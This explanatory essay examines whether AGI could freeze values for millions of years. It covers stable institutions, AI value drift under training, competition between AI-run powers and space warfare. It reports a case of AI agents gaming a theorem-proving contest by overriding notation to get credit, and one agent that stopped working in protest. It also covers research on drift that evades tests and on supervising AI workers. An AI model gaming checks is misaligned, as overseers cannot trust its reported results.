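A dominant institution would have to prevent outsiders from having either weapons that could destroy all of its sites or defences that it could not break. It would also have to stop people from escaping into unclaimed space, where they could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it. Escape would matter less once the institution had claimed all the space within reach.

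A dominant institution might also have to suppress some ideas, although Finnveden and colleagues think this is less likely. Human dictatorships censor people partly because a dissident might win over the army. An institution with loyal AI soldiers would not face this risk unless some arguments could change the values of AI systems too. It might also ban research into better AI if it relied on an older kind that was easier to keep loyal.

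In principle, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's economic output. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make computing far cheaper and the world far richer, and they doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely. MacAskill adds that a regime would have little reason to watch its citizens if it had designed them to support it.

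Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that values could last millions of years on Earth, because a society could survive that long in complete stagnation. Without growth or new technology, it would meet few situations that its founders had not foreseen. To last a trillion years, it would have to leave Earth before the Sun destroyed it and cope with physical events that nobody can now predict. Finnveden and colleagues give at least a 20% probability that a stable society could last that long, and they think it more likely than not if alien civilisations are ignored.

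They consider aliens the most likely source of disruption, because an alien civilisation could already be stronger at first contact, but they expect contact to be billions of years away. All of these estimates are about whether such a society is possible, not whether anyone will build it.

### Learning and reflection

AI systems that do useful work have to keep learning about the world, and what they learn might change their values. Error correction can't prevent this, because a system can reach a new conclusion even when its hardware processes every bit correctly.

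In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning left untouched. Finnveden and colleagues accept that he may be right, since human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. Their case therefore relies on the institution's procedures. The institution could often reset its AI workers to an earlier, tested state. Workers that needed long experience would be supervised by copies that had learned less, and so had been less exposed to anything that might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues think these supervisors could still block catastrophic actions, though they might miss a subtle change in values.

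Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that resetting and testing minds in this way might be a moral catastrophe if the minds were conscious. A government whose constitution denied digital minds any moral standing would not share this concern.

Drift can also be hard to distinguish from a sensible response to new facts. If most people had computer hardware in their heads, for example, the founders' concept of a digital mind might no longer divide the population usefully. Finnveden and colleagues suggest showing a summary of the latest reasoning to a less-informed copy of the original judge. If that copy thought the reasoning broke a rule the founders never wanted broken, the institution would have found drift. It would also be a warning sign if judges reached different verdicts because they had heard the same arguments in a different order.

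If an institution could not resolve such a disagreement, it could choose a safe compromise and keep the troublesome argument away from its AI systems. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy. Even incoherent values might then last, because nobody would examine them closely enough to notice the incoherence.

Careful reflection might lead very different institutions to much the same conclusions, for example if there are moral truths to discover. Finnveden and colleagues concede that, in that case, only institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions could freeze whatever values they liked.

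### What happens to the values of today's AI models?

Researchers can already test whether a language model's values survive further training. Developers usually first train a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for answers that people or other programs prefer.

The later rewards often change values little. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked small open models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion at many points during training. The models' stances shifted early in supervised fine-tuning, and training on standard preference data barely moved them afterwards. Most of the paired answers in that data differed more in style than in values. When the researchers used pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one training method shifted the stances considerably, while another hardly changed them.

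A team at Google DeepMind (2026) found something similar in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the released versions in tests of safety-related behaviour. The team warns against assuming the same of other models.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), however, describes attempts to teach models values at an intermediate stage of training. Some effects lasted through later reinforcement learning, and others disappeared.

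Training that directly opposes a value can do much more damage. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to follow a short constitution, then rewarded it for breaking some of the rules. The earlier training did not stop the model from learning to break them, although some of its effects survived elsewhere. For example, a preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, while a preference for America often faded. When the model broke the rule against causing harm, its reasoning usually included an argument that the rule did not apply. An institution could lose its values in the same way, by arguing that its rules do not apply while leaving its constitution unchanged.

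How easily developers can undo a model's preference depends on the training method they use. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave models political leanings of different strengths and then tried to remove them. Further supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of Democratic and Republican answers restored balance from every starting point. Other methods left much of the original leaning in place, and some could not remove a strong leaning with any mixture.

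Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the larger models' answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. The smaller models picked up the larger models' leanings, although the questions did not ask for opinions. If one AI system on the panel of judges had learned from another's output, the two might therefore share errors even if they had different designs.

Ordinary tests may miss a change in values. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and both became more self-interested. One of the models normally reasons before it answers, and its answers showed almost no change unless nearly all the advice was harmful or Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

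These experiments provide little evidence about AGI over a million years. Most use small models, and several train a model to acquire or abandon a value. They also test what happens when someone changes a model's weights, so they apply to the institution's working AI systems but not to the unaltered originals in its archive. They suggest that the working systems' values are at real risk of drifting, and that whoever controls the training can often rewrite them. This control would help founders install their values, but it would also help a disloyal insider replace them.

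### Decay and faction

Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. He also notes that software never ages but "consistently rots".

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how large systems rot. Programmers keep altering a large program to add features or suit new hardware. Their changes entangle parts that used to be separate, so each further change takes more work, until someone scraps the program and writes a new one. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Hanson worries that a world government might rot too. With less to fear from outside, its factions could concentrate on fighting one another for wealth and privileges.

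Rot of this kind makes a system harder to change, so it threatens an institution's survival more than its values. A rotting world government might keep its constitution intact until it collapsed. But even a small, steady risk of collapse would eventually bring it down. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the government would have to keep that risk below about 1 in 1.4 million each year.

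The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have some defences that no empire has had. It could restore its software and staff to a tested state, and programmers in a stagnant society would have few reasons to keep changing the software.

Loyal AI would not settle quarrels among the people it served. If a council of a hundred founders split, the army would have to obey one side or the other. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even that might not prevent conflict because, as Finnveden and colleagues note, each copy of a human might pursue its own happiness. They would rather rely on newly designed AI systems, whose makers could leave out such selfish goals.

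Hanson's doubts depend on how competent the government is. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long. He is more worried about futarchy, his proposal for using betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal. A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising. If betting markets could make a world government that capable, AGI presumably could too.

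### A single point of failure

A world government's mistakes affect everyone, and Hanson lists global suicide among the risks of having one. The danger is greater if one body interprets the constitution for the whole world. Finnveden and colleagues favour central interpretation because AI systems that interpreted the values separately might diverge and come into conflict. They suggest having several interpreters settle any disagreement before anyone acts on a ruling, so that one faulty interpreter doesn't mislead the others.

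That would catch an error that only one interpreter made, but not one they all shared. The founders could reduce shared errors by using minds with very different designs. But such minds would be more likely to disagree about what the constitution meant, and somebody would have to decide between them.

Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world but could not in a world of separate powers.

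### A ruler who changes course

The person in charge might also decide to change the values. MacAskill does not think a global dictatorship would settle the future completely, because the dictator could give up power or spend years reconsidering moral questions. But he thinks it would make serious reflection less likely. Moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator would not have to listen to anyone who disagreed. MacAskill also expects people who seize such power to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average.

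Finnveden and colleagues argue only that founders could bind themselves, and they acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would want to pursue a goal they could not later change.

### What does the absence of rivals add?

Dominance removes the threat of conquest, along with the example of richer neighbours that, in Caplan's view, undermined Soviet communism. It also makes the drawbacks of internal control much easier to bear. A country with strong competitors may have to use the most capable AI available, even if nobody fully understands it. A dominant institution could study one system for decades before trusting it, reset its digital workers so often that they learned slowly, or ban new technology altogether. It could accept growth five percentage points a year below what was possible, because no rival could overtake it.

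A dominant institution could store its founders' minds, consult fresh copies of them and supervise its workers. These methods would not correct a blind spot that all the judges shared, reconcile quarrelling founders or stop a ruler from having second thoughts. A power with rivals would face the same problems and have less time to solve them, but it could use the same methods, because none of them requires control of the whole world.

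## Could values freeze in a world of many powers with faithful AI agents?

Values could freeze in a world of many powers if no one's values affected how much power they gained or kept. Each power would need AI agents that served its values faithfully and competed as well as anybody else's. The frozen values would be a mixture, with each set keeping roughly the share of the world that its holders had at the start.

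### Stability by default

In their report for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe four conditions under which values might stabilise by default, and call the combination "not very unlikely". Each condition would remove a cause of past changes in values.

| Condition | What it would stop | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Technological maturity | Inventions that favour new values | The printing press, which helped Protestantism to spread |
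| Human immortality | New generations and leaders replacing old ones | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and China, which Caplan considers by far the biggest source of ideological change there |
| Cheap, stable alignment of AGI with any goal | Soldiers, officials and successors pursuing aims of their own | Coups that the army joined or failed to stop |
| AGI that competes equally well whatever its goal | Groups gaining power because of what they value | Farming societies, which accepted hierarchy, displacing foragers |

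Technological maturity, immortality and stable alignment mainly stop people and institutions from changing their values. Equal competitiveness instead stops selection among existing values. The argument for an enforcer depends on the premise that some values help their holders gain resources, and equal competitiveness contradicts that premise.

None of the four conditions rules out war, so a power could still lose territory through a mistake or bad luck. If every war were a fair bet, each power's expected share of the world would stay the same, but its actual share would rise and fall at random, and a power that lost everything could not come back. After enough wars, one power would own the whole world. A power that began with 30% of the resources would have a 30% chance of being that power. A lasting mixture therefore also requires that conquest end at some point.

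### Successors with the same values

AI systems will probably design better AI systems, which will design better ones in turn. Suppose this happens across a whole economy and no single system pulls far ahead. If every system could build successors that shared its values perfectly, the initial mixture of values would pass unchanged down the generations and ultimately determine how the universe was used. One name for this is "value lock-in via perfect delegation".

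Perfect delegation is a demanding standard. A power that replaced its AI systems once a century would replace them 10,000 times in a million years. To have an even chance of keeping its values throughout, it would have to keep the risk of a lasting change at each replacement below about 1 in 14,000. If it replaced them every ten years, the limit would be about 1 in 144,000. An archive of original minds would help, because the power could compare each new system with the first one as well as with its predecessor. Technological maturity might help more, since a power that already had the best possible AI would have little reason to redesign it.

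In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes further ways for values to persist without a world ruler. The simplest is immortality, which would let the people who hold power during the transition to AGI keep their power and basic values indefinitely.

People who chose to die could still design their successors. Most new minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually choose their children's preferences too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, a generation that designed the next one to share its norms could end moral progress without intending to freeze values.

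People may also be able to modify themselves. A religious believer could choose to be permanently certain that the religion is true, whatever evidence came later. A party member could prove loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks the pressure to do this might not be limited to extremists, because communities could push their members to adopt an unshakeable disgust for views the community considers racist or communist.

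These mechanisms can fix what people value, but not how much of the world those people control. A faithful agent also doesn't freeze the values of an owner who can still change them, because it will follow the new values. Hard freezing requires either owners who have fixed their own preferences or agents that serve a fixed set of values instead of a living person.

### Copying the winner's strategy

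In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) proposes that agents with different values could compete equally well by copying one another. The name comes from the mathematics of games, where mathematicians can sometimes prove that the second player has no winning strategy by showing that the first player could use it instead.

Christiano imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI system with alien goals controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If each group could do whatever the AI did to gain influence, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI. Together they would keep 99%. They would not need to know yet what to do with it, because money and territory are useful for almost any purpose. An AI investor, for example, can buy the same shares whatever its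 client values.

Christiano gives reasons for treating this as a plausible default but doesn't prove it, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the difficulty of aligning AI the most important, but that problem doesn't arise if delegation is perfect. Another is that people want things other than future influence. If the AI spent everything on gaining influence while people spent only a tenth of their resources on it, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

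Patient agents could apply the same idea to the race for space. In Hanson's model of that race, colonists who spent anything on art or happiness fell behind those who spent everything on speed. But colonists could postpone such spending by sending out probes that spread as fast as anyone else's and turned to other goals only when no territory was left to reach. The probes would have to carry a huge amount of technical and astronomical data anyway, so instructions for what to do afterwards would add almost nothing. A short command to obey later messages from home might be enough.

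Suppose the extra data slowed a probe by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind its fastest rival, a delay of less than four days. Over an unlimited distance, even that small difference in speed would eventually let the rival reach new galaxies well ahead of it. But because the universe is expanding, no probe can ever reach galaxies more than some billions of light years away. Within that distance, chance differences such as collisions and the gaps between stars would matter far more than a delay of a few days.

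The plan works only if the probes still have their original values when the race ends and their owners can hold what the probes have reached. It suits people who care mainly about how resources are finally used. Someone who cares about what happens along the way may have much more to lose by waiting.

### A world of three blocs

Suppose three blocs, North, East and South, hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's resources. North gives digital minds full legal rights, East denies that they have any moral standing, and South lets their owners decide. If all three grow by 3% a year, each will be about 19 times richer after a century, but their shares will not change. As long as this continues, digital minds will have rights in half the world and no protection in another 30%.

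Suppose that forcing digital minds to work without rest is profitable. East and South do it, but North refuses and so grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly. The earlier formula for a growth handicap gives the following shares.

| Years | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 44% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 59.6% | 39.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 60% | 40% |

East and South stay at a ratio of three to two because neither has a handicap relative to the other. The world's mixture of values still becomes stable, but North's values have almost disappeared from it. If growth had ended after the first thousand years and borders had held from then on, North would have kept 27%.

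North could copy its rivals by exploiting digital minds for 10,000 years and granting them rights afterwards. This would make sense if North cared only about the minds that existed at the end. If it believes exploitation is wrong whenever it happens, it cannot postpone acting on this value without giving it up. Strategy-stealing therefore protects values about how to use resources much better than values about how to get them.

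North could also try to negotiate. Its prospects would depend on whether East and South exploited digital minds reluctantly, to keep up with each other, or had no wish to stop.

### Races and locusts

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, whose argument depends on this difference. He asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if AI did all the work faithfully, which sets aside the familiar worries that human workers will be unable to compete with AI and that AI will be hard to align. Most of his reasoning applies equally to bad values that somebody wants to freeze.

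Some competition is negative-sum, meaning it leaves all the competitors worse off than they could have been. Two blocs might burn most of a galaxy's resources racing to settle it, even though both would have preferred to go slowly and divide it. Arms races often have the same structure. The remedy is an agreement that all sides can trust, which is hard to reach. But nobody wants the waste for its own sake, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible.

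An agreement can't restrain rivals who want to do exactly what makes them win. Carlsmith gives the example of "locust-like" values, whose holders want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. If burning a whole galaxy would let colonists travel to the next one 1% faster, even a machine that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips might accept a truce, because it could turn the unburned galaxies into paperclips, but locusts would refuse because they want to burn them.

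Locusts would also be a serious problem for patient colonists. Colonists who refused to burn galaxies, and so travelled 1% more slowly, would be 100 million light years behind after ten billion, instead of a hundredth of a light year. If they burned the galaxies too, they would keep pace but have little left to enjoy. The danger therefore depends on how much extra speed the fuel could provide. Carlsmith says this is a question about the physics of space settlement, on which he is not an expert.

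Carlsmith admits that choosing locusts as the opponent is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick the rival from all possible values, and it would be surprising if none of them had an advantage. Real competition might never produce that rival, so locusts are not inevitable. But selection could still move values towards the locusts' in small steps, if people who come to value power for its own sake, as well as for what it gets them, gain a slight edge over people who do not.

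It is also doubtful that values can be ranked from least to most competitive. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Among values, too, A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Competition might then never settle on one winner, but it could still change the original mixture.

### Advantages that others cannot copy

Ordinary moral constraints are also a handicap, because a power that will not lie, steal or torture cannot copy a strategy that requires these things. The success of liberal societies over the past hundred years is some evidence that behaving decently helps societies succeed. But Carlsmith warns that a century is a small sample from which to judge every possible political system.

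Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how competition weakened a constraint among AI agents at Google DeepMind that were trying to prove mathematical theorems. Some found that they could get credit by overriding the notation instead of producing a real proof. Some agents that had begun honestly started cheating after cheaters beat them with a fraction of the effort. One agent instead filed bug reports calling for disqualifications and announced that it would stop proving theorems until the contest was fair again, which kept it honest but took it out of the competition. The case is weak evidence about agents built specifically to hold a value under pressure, but it illustrates that competition can change how competitors behave as well as which of them survive.

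Caution can be a disadvantage too. A power that stops to reflect, or tests each new technology for dangers, may lose to one that does neither, even if the reckless power is making a mistake by its own standards. Recklessness can also help in bargaining. Christiano imagines 1% of the world's agents threatening to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% cannot make the same threat if they care whether the world survives.

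Some values require their holders to protect something fragile. An AI that wanted only paperclips could threaten people with a plague, and they would have no equivalent threat to make in return. Christiano notes that machines could also be the more vulnerable side, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. As a last resort, some people could go into cold storage and have their AI agents revive them once the danger had passed, though most people would hate to live in a world where that was necessary.

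Powers that don't care whether their values drift might be a particular problem for those trying to keep theirs frozen. A power that doesn't mind what its successors want can experiment freely, while one that insists on faithful successors has to test each new design and may hesitate to send copies of itself far away. Countries have often lost control of their colonies, yet some of those colonies became extremely influential.

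This advantage is limited, because a power that neglects its successors' values is less likely to have successors who share them. The winners might therefore keep changing, with no one set of values gaining for long. Even so, the share held by people with frozen values would shrink. They would be safer after technological maturity, when reckless experimenters would have no better designs left to find.

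Persuasion may also favour simple creeds, such as "maximise the complexity of the universe", over subtle ones. If an AI agent serves whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect the agent by changing the owner's mind. Owners could avoid this by refusing to talk to outsiders, but most people would find that a great sacrifice. They could also make themselves impossible to persuade through the kind of self-modification that MacAskill describes. Fear of manipulation might then lead people to freeze their values even if they had never wanted to.

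Bad values can have any of these handicaps too. Carlsmith accepts that a bad value system could also have strict rules or vulnerable people to protect, in which case neither side would gain an advantage from them. The value systems in a lasting mixture can have handicaps, but those handicaps have to be about the same size.

### Would competition favour recognisable values?

Some people who expect many competing AI systems are more hopeful. They point out that kindness and honesty evolved under competition, because groups that cooperated beat individuals who did not. AI systems that had to deal with one another might develop similar values for the same reason.

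Fierce competition does not always produce uniformity either. Plankton species compete for much the same sunlight and nutrients, but the ocean contains a great many of them. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

If something similar happened among the three blocs, North's handicap would not stay constant. As North shrank, East and South might direct more of their efforts against each other, or North's reputation for restraint might make it a sought-after trading partner. North's share could then settle at a low but stable level, and the mixture could last without the blocs being equally competitive. But the effect might not be strong enough. The plankton example also supports only the survival of variety, because the species keep evolving in response to one another.

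The argument from cooperation depends on conditions that advanced AI might remove. Honesty is a useful rule for agents of similar strength who cannot work out the consequences of every betrayal. A sufficiently intelligent system could calculate each time whether to keep a promise, without valuing promises. A system much stronger than the others might gain little by cooperating. Systems that could read one another's thoughts would have less need for trust, and systems with different goals might merge into one that pursued a compromise.

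Critics add that cooperation for advantage is not friendship, since agents who cooperate only because it benefits them will betray their allies once it no longer does. The cooperating agents also might not include people, or any conscious beings at all. Companies make contracts and protect their reputations, but few people would want a future that contained only companies. Humanity's treatment of animals suggests that members of a species can cooperate closely with each other and still treat weaker species badly.

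Even if the hopeful view is right, it offers little help to someone who wants to freeze a particular constitution. The values that survived would be the ones competition rewarded, and they might change whenever the rewards changed.

### Keeping out the exceptions

Faithful AI agents could therefore preserve a mixture of values if all the values compete almost equally well, or if something keeps out the ones that compete better. As with any growth handicap, how close to equal the values would have to be depends on how long growth lasts and whether borders hold afterwards.

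Carlsmith considers several ways a government could keep out the exceptions. It could forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or limit space settlement, population growth and the build-up of weapons. He finds such powers frightening, because whoever held them could also impose tyranny or stagnation. He compares their use to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that none of them could overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of this control, at least over locust-like agents. Keeping out the exceptions would be easier if only a narrow range of values had to be excluded.

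An enforcer could do this without deciding what everyone else should value. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superhuman AI system, perhaps built under a treaty between the United States and China, to keep the peace. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of AI systems that could overpower it. Governments would handle ordinary crimes and disputes. The major powers could amend the system's duties or retire it by consensus.

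The proposal is meant to prevent lock-in, but its peacekeeper could also protect a mixture of frozen values from conquest. Peace alone would not protect North, which lost its share of the world to faster-growing blocs without a war. The peacekeeper would also have to restrain growth, or at least stop the faster blocs from claiming everything outside North's borders. In the essay, its role does include blocking premature claims to space. A peacekeeper powerful enough to do this everywhere would be a central enforcer, even if it let each bloc choose its own values.

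The essay also considers a less centralised version, in which a Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies and an American system would oversee the rest of the world. It leaves open what would happen if the two systems disagreed.

The blocs could instead each promise to keep locusts out of their own territory. But a single failure might be enough to defeat this arrangement, since locusts that escaped East's control could threaten North and South. A joint force that could stop them wherever they appeared would again be a central enforcer. Without one, each bloc would have to be able to defend its own territory against anything its neighbours let loose.

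## Could secure territory do the work of an enforcer?

Secure territory could partly replace an enforcer, because an owner with secure borders could ignore faster-growing neighbours. But the owner would have to survive until its borders were secure, and would still need some way to control change inside them.

### Defence-dominance

Scholars of international relations call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea central in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Jervis argued that this dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage, and suggested testing for that advantage by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends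 on attack.

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann refined the test in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998). They compare the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. The result depends on weapons, geography, and how easily a conqueror can use captured resources to conquer more.

Defenders' advantages have never lasted, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome defences such as castles and trenches. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that this cycle could end. If defence still had the advantage at technological maturity, no later invention could overturn it, and a balance of power could last indefinitely with no dominant state. Owners might then trade or give away some of their territory, but what they ended up with would depend heavily on how territory was first distributed.

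The Andaman Islanders show how much this argument relies on technological maturity. The sea once protected them from farmers, but Britain founded a penal colony on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence then killed most of the Great Andamanese. The people of North Sentinel Island still live apart, but their isolation now depends partly on an enforcer, India, whose law forbids outsiders to approach.

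### How strong would defence have to be?

A simple illustration shows what "much cheaper" has to mean. Suppose that one unit of defence offsets *r* units of attack. An owner with a share *x* of the world's resources can then withstand an attack worth *rx*, while everyone else combined can mount an attack worth 1 − *x*. The owner is safe against all of them if *rx* > 1 − *x*, which is the same as

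*x* > 1/(1 + *r*).

| Units of attack offset by one unit of defence (*r*) | Share an owner must exceed to be safe | Most owners who can all be safe at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 4 |
| 99 | 1% | 99 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% | 999,999 |

In the three-bloc example, North's refusal to exploit digital minds cut its share of the world from 50% to 27% in a thousand years and to 0.7% in five thousand. With *r* at 4, North would still be safe after a thousand years, but after five thousand it would need an *r* above 140. An owner whose values slow its growth therefore needs either secure borders early or a very strong defensive advantage later.

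The condition is too strict where the whole world is unlikely to unite against one owner, which will usually be the case. To be safe from a single rival with share *y*, an owner needs only *x* > *y*/*r*. The condition also assumes that the owner spends everything on defence, which makes it too lenient. If *r* were 99 but the owner spent only a twentieth of its resources on defence while its enemies spent everything on attack, the share it needed to be safe would rise from 1% to about 17%.

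A moderate advantage would therefore protect a few great powers much better than a galaxy of small ones. If *r* were 20, no more than 20 owners could all be safe against an alliance of all the others. A billion equal owners would need *r* to be about a billion, or some reason to expect that large alliances would never form.

### War across great distances

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defenders would have a strong advantage in a war between galaxies. He considers an attack on the Milky Way from Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away, and assumes that both galaxies have reached technological maturity and can use nearly all their matter and energy. Millidge, who is not a physicist, concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender and would probably lose more than it could gain.

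In *War in space* (2026), a talk based on the essay, Rob Wiblin considers three types of weapon. The first is a laser powered by stars across a whole galaxy. It might deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second, and it would give no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away would see its target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a planet on a predictable orbit, but not a habitat that kept changing course at random.

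*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of the physics, finds that Millidge's treatment of how light spreads is off by ten orders of magnitude, though it concedes that the main conclusion may still hold. By the standard formula, focusing infrared light on a spot 300 kilometres wide in Andromeda would take an array of mirrors roughly 100 million kilometres across. The need for such large mirrors favours defenders, who can fire over much shorter distances.

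The second weapon is a projectile travelling at close to the speed of light. It can steer towards a moving target, but light from its launch arrives first and gives the defender some warning. The defender could deflect the projectile rather than destroy it. If it were travelling at 90% of the speed of light and were still a light year away, a sideways push of less than 40 centimetres per second would shift its path by the width of the Earth. The defender would also have to overpower the projectile's thrusters or blind its sensors, but Wiblin expects this to take far fewer resources than launching it.

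The third weapon, an invasion fleet, would have to carry its own fuel for braking, because nobody at the destination would help it slow down. Millidge explains this in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). If a ship's exhaust left the engine at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping from half the speed of light would take about 240 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrived, and stopping from 90% would take about 2.5 million tonnes. The exhaust would also be visible for thousands of years.

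These arguments are weaker for neighbouring stars than for neighbouring galaxies. The warning time before a projectile arrives shrinks in proportion to the distance, even if the defender sees the launch.

| Distance | Warning at 90% of the speed of light | Warning at 99% of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 1.1 years | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 light years | 110 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

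Five weeks might be enough for a civilisation with lasers already in place, but Millidge analyses a very different situation.

Safety also reduces efficiency. Wiblin recommends scattering a civilisation among billions of moving habitats, which would use energy less efficiently than fixed collectors around stars. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk likewise suggests that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge. An owner who wanted both might then have to devote far more resources to defence.

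The same commenter put the chance that space is defence-dominant at perhaps 80%, meaning roughly that whoever reaches resources first can defend them easily. The commenter reasoned that things in space are far away and hard to reach in time. In the talk, Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident of this, which surprises him. His doubts seem reasonable, since the estimate is a personal judgement about weapons that nobody has built.

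Analysts disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in present-day space. Brian Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), argues that advances in military technology, mobility and surveillance favour attackers in orbit. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of small satellites are shifting the advantage to defenders. Neither argument is much evidence about war between stars, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about more distant predictions.

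### Destruction without conquest

An enemy may be able to destroy territory that it could never capture. Destroying everything an owner has would end the lock-in of the owner's values just as surely as capturing it would.

Owners can deter some attackers by threatening to burn their own fuel and wreck their own machines if they start losing. This scorched-earth policy would discourage attackers who wanted the resources, including an AI that wanted to turn them into paperclips, but not those who hated the defender's way of life. Locust-like agents, who want resources burned, might welcome it.

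The threat of retaliation could help make territory secure. Jervis argued that nuclear weapons can make states secure even when they cannot protect their cities, as long as each could still strike back after an attack. Wiblin similarly recommends that a galactic civilisation keep a hidden force for retaliation. But the threat deters only enemies who have something they are afraid to lose.

Some physical disasters would be much worse, because they could spread from one site to everywhere. The usual example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space falls into a lower-energy state. A bubble of this state would destroy everything it reached, and it would expand at almost the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate thought it about 40% likely that agents in our universe could cause something like this. The estimate of defence-dominance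 excludes vacuum decay because it would not win anyone resources.

If one settled star system in a million would trigger a disaster like vacuum decay, a galaxy with a billion settled systems would contain about a thousand that would do it. Strong borders would be useless against it, so someone would have to prevent the attempt wherever it was made. Whoever did so would be close to a central enforcer, although they would need to suppress only one kind of act. If vacuum decay is impossible, and nothing else can spread in the same way, this argument for an enforcer fails.

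### Before the borders are secure

Even if mature civilisations are nearly impossible to conquer, young ones may be vulnerable. Millidge makes an explicit exception for them, and Wiblin points out that humanity lives on a single planet whose orbit is predictable for billions of years. One power might therefore take control before anyone else had secure territory.

A group could gain an advantage over its rivals at three stages. On Earth, it might have much better AI, or machines that could build copies of themselves. In the Solar System, it might collect most of the Sun's energy. In the galaxy, it might reach most of the stars first. The second stage could be decisive because the Sun produces about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and whoever controlled that power could probably stop others from leaving the Solar System.

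A Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could collect the energy. The first collectors would power machines that mine asteroids or planets for material to build more. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg describe a plan for dismantling Mercury in which 99% of the material arrives in the last four of 31 years. A small head start could therefore become a very large lead.

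Suppose two rivals each double their collecting area every year. If one starts five years before the other, it has 32 times as much power until it begins to run out of space or material. The rival that started later would need *r* above 32 to survive an attack. If they doubled every month instead, a one-year lead would require *r* above 4,000. The leader could also place its collectors closer to the Sun and block its rival's sunlight.

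This argument faces good objections. A year's delay would be disastrous, so any power with self-replicating factories would have strong reasons to start at once, and long leads might therefore be rare. The same explosive growth could happen on Earth first and settle the contest before anyone built a swarm. A superintelligent AI on Earth might defeat a less intelligent opponent that had far more energy. Today's space industry is nowhere near building self-replicating factories, so closing the gap might take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

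A leader might also try to trap its rivals on Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether debris in orbit could block their launches. It roughly estimates that one in two million launches beyond orbit would currently end in a fatal collision, because a rocket crosses the dangerous region in minutes. Even a severe accidental chain reaction of collisions would probably not close off space. In a pessimistic case, about 22% of launches would fail, which would raise the cost of each successful launch by about 28%.

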